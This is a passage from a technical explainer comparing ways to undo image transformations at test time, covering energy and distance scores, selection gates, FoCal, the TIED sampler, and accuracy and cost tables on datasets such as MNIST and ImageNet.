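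$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}d\big(h(x),h_{(j)}\big)$$

Here $h_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th closest stored feature vector, and $d$ is the Euclidean distance, the cosine distance or a mixture of the two.

### What a distance can reject

A made-up example shows how the scores differ. A network has three features and two classes, "shirt" and "bag". The first two features are the logits, and the third affects neither logit. The stored training features are (6, 0, 0) for an upright shirt and (0, 6, 0) for an upright bag, and each distance is to the nearest of these. In every column, a lower value means a more familiar pose.

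| Version of a shirt picture | Features | Energy | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | (5.5, 0.5, 0) | −5.51 | 0.71 | 0.004 |
| Tilted, with a large third feature | (7, 0, 5) | −7.00 | 5.10 | 0.186 |
| Enlarged, with a very strong response | (12, 0, 0) | −12.00 | 6.00 | 0.000 |
| Sideways, with the features of a bag | (0, 6, 0) | −6.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The energy ranks the upright shirt last. It does not depend on the third feature, which lies in the null space of the last layer, and it ranks an image higher when the leading logit increases. Both distances reject the tilted shirt because no training image had such a third feature. Only the Euclidean distance rejects the enlarged shirt, since the cosine distance does not depend on vector length.

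No score in the table rejects the sideways shirt. Its features exactly match those of an upright bag, as in the two-detector example, so it looks familiar in every comparison with the training data. Replacing the score can therefore remove peaks that depend on features outside the range seen in training, but not peaks where the encoder gives an image of one class the features of another.

### The comparison on rotated photographs

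The clearest test used SI-Rotation, in which the pasted objects are rotated. A ResNet-50 classified each picture after a search over evenly spaced rotations. There were only 17, so the search could check them all, and a poor result can't be due to stopping too early.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 48.0% |
| Lowest energy | 48.3% |
| Average prediction over 16 rotations | 54.9% |
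| Lowest nearest-neighbour distance | 60.7% |

The energy search improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. The nearest-neighbour search, which used the same classifier and rotations, was 12.4 points more accurate than the energy search. So for at least 12 percent of the pictures, the energy search chose a pose that the classifier got wrong when another available pose would have been classified correctly. This is one of the most direct measurements of the harm misleading dips in energy can do.

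Some of these dips may have occurred because the energy favoured the pose with the upright background. SI-Rotation turns the object but presumably leaves the background upright, so straightening the object tilts the scene behind it.

The nearest-neighbour score also had the advantage of extra data and tuning. Lindner and colleagues took its stored features from a pool of about 86,000 ImageNet pictures and tuned its settings on other ImageNet pictures that they had rotated. The energy score has no comparable settings to tune.

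Distance scores also did best on the other datasets. A nearest-neighbour score was best on MNIST, EMNIST and ModelNet10 (three-dimensional objects), and a prototype score was best on TU Berlin (sketches). Laplace scores and ViM did better than the plain logit scores but worse than the distance scores. Changing the activations made little difference.

### Getting closer to the lowest score

The nine search methods differed less than the scores did. Random search tries poses spread evenly over the permitted range, and a refined version also improves the best of them by following the gradient. The others were simulated annealing, gradient descent from several starting points, and five methods that handle one transformation at a time, including ITS. Each method could use up to 60 evaluations per image, and a gradient step counted as two.

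Refined random search was the most accurate on MNIST, EMNIST and ModelNet10. It beat plain random search by 1.0 to 2.5 points and ITS by 2.7 to 4.4 points. On TU Berlin, where Lindner and colleagues didn't use gradients because of the computation required, ITS reached 25.3 percent accuracy and plain random search 21.1 percent. These figures are averages over three scores: the energy, a nearest-neighbour distance and a trained score.

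They also measured how close each search came to the lowest score that any method found:

$$\text{Error}=\frac{S_{\text{found}}-S_{\min}}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}}$$

Searches with a smaller error often weren't more accurate, as they should have been if the lowest score reliably marked a correctly classified pose. On the two sets of handwritten characters, a search along one transformation at a time had errors of 0.30 and 0.22, compared with 0.36 and 0.27 for refined random search, but its accuracy was 2.9 and 5.0 points lower. On TU Berlin, the same method had the largest error, 0.69, and the highest accuracy, 28.7 percent.

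A better search can therefore make classification worse, because it also finds more false minima. Limiting the range of transformations can help by leaving fewer false minima to find, as the earlier test with milder scaling and shearing suggested.

### Good detectors aren't always good guides

A detector compares the scores of different images with a common threshold, while a search compares the scores of versions of the same image. *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* explains that adding the same amount to the score of every version of an image doesn't change which pose the search chooses, although it could make a detector unreliable.

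Lindner and colleagues tested whether they could choose a score's settings by how well it detected transformed EMNIST images. They measured detection by the share of transformed images accepted at a fixed threshold, the share of pairs in which the original scored better than its transformed version, and AUROC. None of these measures led to the best settings for the search, so they tuned the scores directly on accuracy after the search, which takes much more computation and requires labelled validation images.

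The pairwise test failed even though it compares versions of the same image. The search makes many comparisons, and one mistake can be enough to select a false pose. If the upright image beat each false pose 99 percent of the time and the comparisons were independent, it would beat all 60 candidates in only 55 percent of searches. This figure is only an illustration, because real comparisons aren't independent and many nearby poses are good enough for the classifier.

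### Comparison with retraining

Methods that use transformed images in training were much more accurate. The next table gives accuracy on original images, then on transformed images. The trained score comes from a separate network that predicts whether the unchanged classifier will be right. The last column uses the distance score that did best in validation, with refined random search or, where gradients required too much computation, plain random search.

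| Dataset | Augmented classifier | Search with trained score | Search with OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 / 98.7% | 98.6 / 98.1% | 95.1 / 89.8% |
| EMNIST | 83.2 / 82.1% | 76.7 / 75.6% | 64.4 / 56.1% |
| TU Berlin | 42.4 / 40.7% | 35.0 / 31.2% | 34.0 / 28.1% |
| ModelNet10 | 80.1 / 83.9% | 70.1 / 68.2% | 60.6 / 59.6% |

Equivariant networks did better still. They reached 84.1 and 83.9 percent on EMNIST and 87.8 percent on both versions of ModelNet10.

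Among methods that required no training, the search with an OOD score was still the best on transformed images. On rotated objects from ModelNet10, it reached 59.6 percent accuracy, compared with 27.6 percent for a form of ITS that used a logit energy. But on original images, the search was much less accurate than the classifier alone. Lindner and colleagues attribute this to the search transforming images that were already in a good pose.

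A perfect search would return the same version of an image whether or not the image had been transformed, so the two accuracies in each cell would be equal, apart from the effect of detail lost in the transformation. On EMNIST, the OOD search had a gap of 8.3 points between them, so it often ended at different poses for the same character. On ModelNet10, its accuracies on original and rotated objects differed by only 1.0 point, but it was about 20 points less accurate than the augmented classifier.

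### Two gates

If most images arrive upright, the simplest protection is to search less often. Lindner and colleagues add two tests, which they call gates. The selection gate starts a search only if the input looks unfamiliar:

$$S(x)>\tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ comes from validation images with the same kinds of transformation. The acceptance gate keeps the result only if the score has fallen:

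$$S(g^{*}\cdot x)<S(x)$$

Suppose a shirt has an energy of −6.0 when upright, −3.5 when tilted by 45 degrees and −6.2 when sideways. If the input is upright, an ungated search turns it on its side. The acceptance gate allows this because it only requires the result to have lower energy than the input. Any spurious peak that meets this requirement therefore passes. The gate only stops searches that found nothing better than the input, and including the unchanged image among the candidates would have the same effect.

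With a threshold of −5, the selection gate exempts the upright shirt from the search because its energy is already low enough. The tilted shirt still goes through the search and ends up sideways. If the shirt is already sideways, the gate wrongly classes it as a familiar image and leaves it unchanged. A gate limits which images a false minimum can harm but doesn't remove the false minimum.

Requiring a larger improvement offers some further protection. Lindner and colleagues rescaled the scores by their range on the validation set and accepted a new pose only if it lowered the rescaled score by at least 0.1. If that range were 4 in the shirt example, the energy would have to fall by at least 0.4. This would rule out the change from −6.0 to −6.2 but not the change from −3.5 to −6.2.

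Plots of accuracy at different thresholds show that the selection gate preserved most of the accuracy on original images and considerably improved accuracy on transformed ones. The improvement was smaller than with a search on every image, because the gate let some transformed images through unchanged. The trade-off was best on MNIST. On TU Berlin, gains on transformed sketches came with a larger loss of accuracy on the originals. The stricter acceptance rule improved this trade-off but lowered the highest accuracy reached on transformed sketches.

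The researchers found no dataset with a realistic mixture of transformed and untransformed images, so they used sets in which either all or none of the images were transformed. SI-Rotation is also an easy case for the selection gate, because its artificial backgrounds make the images look unfamiliar whatever the object's pose.

A gate can also choose between two classifiers instead of starting a search. One test on EMNIST used an out-of-distribution (OOD) score to send familiar characters to the ordinary classifier and unfamiliar ones to a classifier trained with augmentation. This worked better than a gated search with the trained score. It requires a second classifier, but it avoids a time-consuming search and doesn't depend on choosing the correct pose.

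### Judging poses with larger models

FoCal, a method by Singhal and colleagues, gets information about typical poses from large pretrained models instead of the classifier's own features. It creates several versions of an image, ranks them by an energy, and passes the best-ranked one to the classifier.

One part of the energy comes from CLIP. Its logits $f_c(x)$ measure how well the picture matches the name of each class $c$:

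$$E_{\text{CLIP}}(x)=\alpha\,\operatorname{mean}_c f_c(x)-\beta\,\max_c f_c(x)$$

The classification tests used $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. With these values, the energy is low when one class matches well and most others match badly. Adding 1 to every logit raises this energy by 0.5, but lowers the ordinary energy by 1. A general increase in the logits therefore can't create a false minimum, but a strong match with one wrong class still can.

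The other part comes from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images by removing noise. FoCal adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the picture and measures how badly the model predicts it:

$$E_{\text{diff}}(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_t,t)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture at noise level $t$ and $\hat\epsilon$ is the model's prediction. The model should predict better on pictures like those in its training data. This part depends on the picture's general appearance rather than on how well it matches a list of classes.

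FoCal minimises a weighted sum of a CLIP score and a Stable Diffusion score. In one comparison, CLIP alone chose the correct orientation for 68.9 percent of pictures, Stable Diffusion alone for 82.7 percent, and the combination for 89.5 percent. The combination's average error was 13.5 degrees. All of this error came from the 10.5 percent of pictures it oriented wrongly, so the average mistake was about 129 degrees. Many of the false minima must therefore have been more than a quarter turn from upright.

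FoCal can try every candidate rotation, but colour has too many possible settings, so there it uses Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a smooth statistical model to the energies measured so far, including its uncertainty between them. It then tries the setting with the greatest expected improvement, balancing poorly explored settings against those near the best result so far, and updates the model. A smooth model could easily miss a narrow minimum, whether genuine or spurious.

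### Results on rotation

Singhal and colleagues rotated ImageNet pictures by random multiples of 45 degrees and had FoCal choose among the same eight orientations. They used only the CLIP energy here to save computation, so these results don't test the combined score. The last column shows how the classifier would perform if it were given the correct angle.

| Classifier | Upright, alone | Upright, FoCal | Rotated, alone | Rotated, FoCal | Rotated, angle known |
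|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 62.4% | 70.8% |
| Vision transformer | 79.4% | 72.7% | 58.8% | 71.2% | 77.4% |
| CLIP | 77.1% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 73.9% | 75.3% |

FoCal improved all three classifiers' results on rotated pictures but worsened them on upright ones. It rotated at least 9 percent of the upright pictures from a pose that ResNet-50 recognised to one that it didn't. CLIP lost only 1.9 points on upright pictures, probably because it is better at recognising unusual poses.

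Always searching raises overall accuracy only if enough of the pictures are rotated. With ResNet-50, FoCal lowers accuracy by 8.9 points on upright pictures and raises it by 13.4 points on randomly rotated ones, so the two effects cancel when 40 percent of the pictures come from the rotated set. The break-even share is 35 percent for the vision transformer and 22 percent for CLIP. Most ordinary photo collections fall below these shares and would need a gate.

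Singhal and colleagues used a simple test to recognise whether a picture was upright. It compared the picture's energy with that of the same picture turned 90 degrees in each direction, rather than with a fixed threshold, and was 95 percent accurate. It would still fail on an upright picture whose energy has a deep false minimum at a quarter turn.

Results on smaller photographs were better. CLIP correctly classified 65.4 percent of rotated CIFAR-10 pictures on its own, 82.8 percent when its predictions were averaged over rotations, and 93.7 percent with FoCal, which chooses a single pose. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 50.6, 61.7 and 76.2 percent.

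FoCal also matched or beat canonicalizers that earlier researchers had trained for the same datasets. How it compares with augmentation is less clear. On rotated CIFAR-10 pictures, a small ResNet reached 72.0 percent with augmentation, 72.1 percent with FoCal and 73.2 percent with both. Lindner and colleagues, by contrast, found a large advantage for augmentation. But FoCal used a much larger model and had to choose among only eight rotations, whereas their image tests combined rotation, scaling and shearing. The exact correction was also always among FoCal's eight candidates, which would not be true for a picture tilted by 20 degrees.

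### Typical doesn't mean correct

Singhal and colleagues warn that "*invariant* doesn't imply *correct*". Their conditions for accuracy, such as lower energy for typical images, often don't hold in practice, as the losses on upright ImageNet pictures show.

FoCal adjusts images towards colours that are common in photographs, which need not be the true ones. In a test of removing colour casts, its median error in the colour of the light was 6.4 degrees, compared with 1.3 degrees for a method designed for this task. Common colours may still be enough for recognition, since in another test FoCal raised CLIP's accuracy by 9.9 points on average under colour changes and by 4.1 points under contrast changes.

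Changing the viewpoint adds a difficulty because a single photograph doesn't show the back of an object. FoCal used a generative model to produce 60 possible views. Accuracy rose from 12 to 62 percent on the hardest viewpoints but fell somewhat on good ones. The search isn't guaranteed to be consistent here, because the transformation isn't reversible and the model must generate the missing parts.

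In this test, FoCal's mean accuracy rose from 79.5 percent with a single view to 84.5 percent when it averaged the predictions for its ten top-ranked views. Averaging over ten random views gave 76.4 percent, so the energy helped exclude bad views even when it didn't identify the best one.

### Sampling transformations

The random sampling in *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* gives every transformation $g$ a probability that depends on the energy of the result:

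$$p(g\mid x)\propto e^{-E(g\cdot x)}$$

The full formula also corrects for transformations that stretch the image, but the experiments leave this correction out.

Sampling takes the width of a minimum into account as well as its depth. Suppose a false minimum is 2 degrees wide with an energy of −7, while the region around the upright pose is 30 degrees wide with an energy of −6. A complete search chooses the false minimum. Sampling chooses the upright region about 85 percent of the time, because

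$$\frac{30\,e^{6}}{30\,e^{6}+2\,e^{7}}\approx0.85$$

Drawing such samples is difficult if the energy has many separate minima. The proposed sampler, called TIED, uses the same principle as image-generating diffusion models but applies the noise to the transformation instead of the pixels:

1. It starts with a random transformation.
2. It tries several random changes to this transformation and combines their energies into an estimate of a smoothed energy curve.
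3. It moves towards lower smoothed energy and adds a small random step.
4. It repeats this with less and less noise, usually 50 times in all.

The strong smoothing at first hides narrow minima, so the sampler moves toward broad regions of low energy. Later steps find the best pose within a region.

The experiments partly give up this advantage because they draw 64 samples for each image and use only the one with the lowest energy. In the example above, at least one of 64 independent samples would almost certainly fall into the narrow false minimum, and the method would then select it. The method still explores the possible transformations before it chooses one.

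### Results of the sampler

The main image test used MNIST digits with two kinds of distortion. Affine transformations combine rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting, while perspective transformations can also make parallel lines converge. A ResNet-18 classified the digits after each search. One energy came from this classifier's logits, and the other from a variational autoencoder trained on undistorted digits.

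| Search | Affine, classifier | Affine, autoencoder | Perspective, classifier | Perspective, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.48% | 55.48% | 87.95% | 87.95% |
| ITS | 67.18% | 45.97% | not tested | not tested |
| FoCal's Bayesian search | 66.97% | 86.38% | 86.45% | 89.69% |
| Gradient search (LieLAC) | 73.79% | 94.38% | 85.93% | 97.39% |
| TIED | 82.64% | 96.95% | 89.84% | 97.43% |

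TIED was the most accurate in every test, though its lead over the gradient search was negligible for perspective transformations with the autoencoder. The FoCal row covers only its search method, because the energies here came from neither CLIP nor Stable Diffusion.

Replacing the classifier's energy with the autoencoder's raised TIED's accuracy on affine digits by 14.3 points. Using ten times as many energy evaluations for the smoothed curve raised it only from 82.6 to 83.8 percent. The classifier reached 99.35 percent on undistorted digits, so most of the remaining errors with the classifier's energy probably came from misleading minima rather than too little searching.

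Under perspective changes, two of the searches that used the classifier's energy did worse than no search. The autoencoder provides a better score, but ITS still did worse with it than the unaided classifier. The paper reports no accuracy for undistorted digits after sampling, so it is unclear how much TIED would harm images that need no correction.

With the autoencoder, TIED also did slightly better than two networks with these transformations built into their design, which reached 95.08 percent on affine and 95.71 percent on perspective digits. This advantage depends on a good model of the training images, which is easy to train for handwritten digits but much harder for photographs of many kinds of objects.

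### Access, cost and remaining failures

The methods require different information about the classifier. The best scores in Lindner and colleagues' framework require the network's internal features and a collection of training images, so their description of the framework as black-box applies only to logit scores.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
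| Search with a logit score | Logits | One network pass per pose | Confident responses to unfamiliar poses |
| Search with a feature distance | Features, training images, labelled validation images | One pass per pose, plus storage | Poses whose features resemble another class |
| Selection gate | A score and a suitable threshold | One pass, plus a search when needed | Wrong poses that already look familiar |
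| FoCal | Large pretrained models | Several passes through those models | Typical-looking poses that are wrong |
| TIED | Gradients of the energy | Repeated sampling | A false minimum among the samples |
| Averaging over rotations | Predictions | One pass per rotation | Many poses that favour the same wrong class |
| Augmented training | Permission to retrain | Training, then one pass | Isolated poses and untrained transformations |
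| Equivariant network | A new architecture | Training from scratch | Classes that differ only by pose |

The extra storage and time for a distance score depend on the size of the classifier. For the small MNIST network, storing training features raised storage from 19 to 230 megabytes, and running with the search took 26 percent longer than with the energy. For ResNet-50 on SI-Rotation, the extra time was under 5 percent because the network itself took much longer to run. A prototype score stores only one average per class and added about 0.1 megabytes on MNIST.

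FoCal took about half a second per image for eight rotations with CLIP alone. With five steps of Stable Diffusion added, it would need roughly 56 times the computation of a single CLIP classification, although much of that work can run in parallel. On 10,000 affine digits, ITS took 12 minutes, TIED took 37 minutes (0.2 seconds per digit), and FoCal's Bayesian search took 7 hours. The two networks with built-in transformations needed 36 hours of training but no search afterwards.
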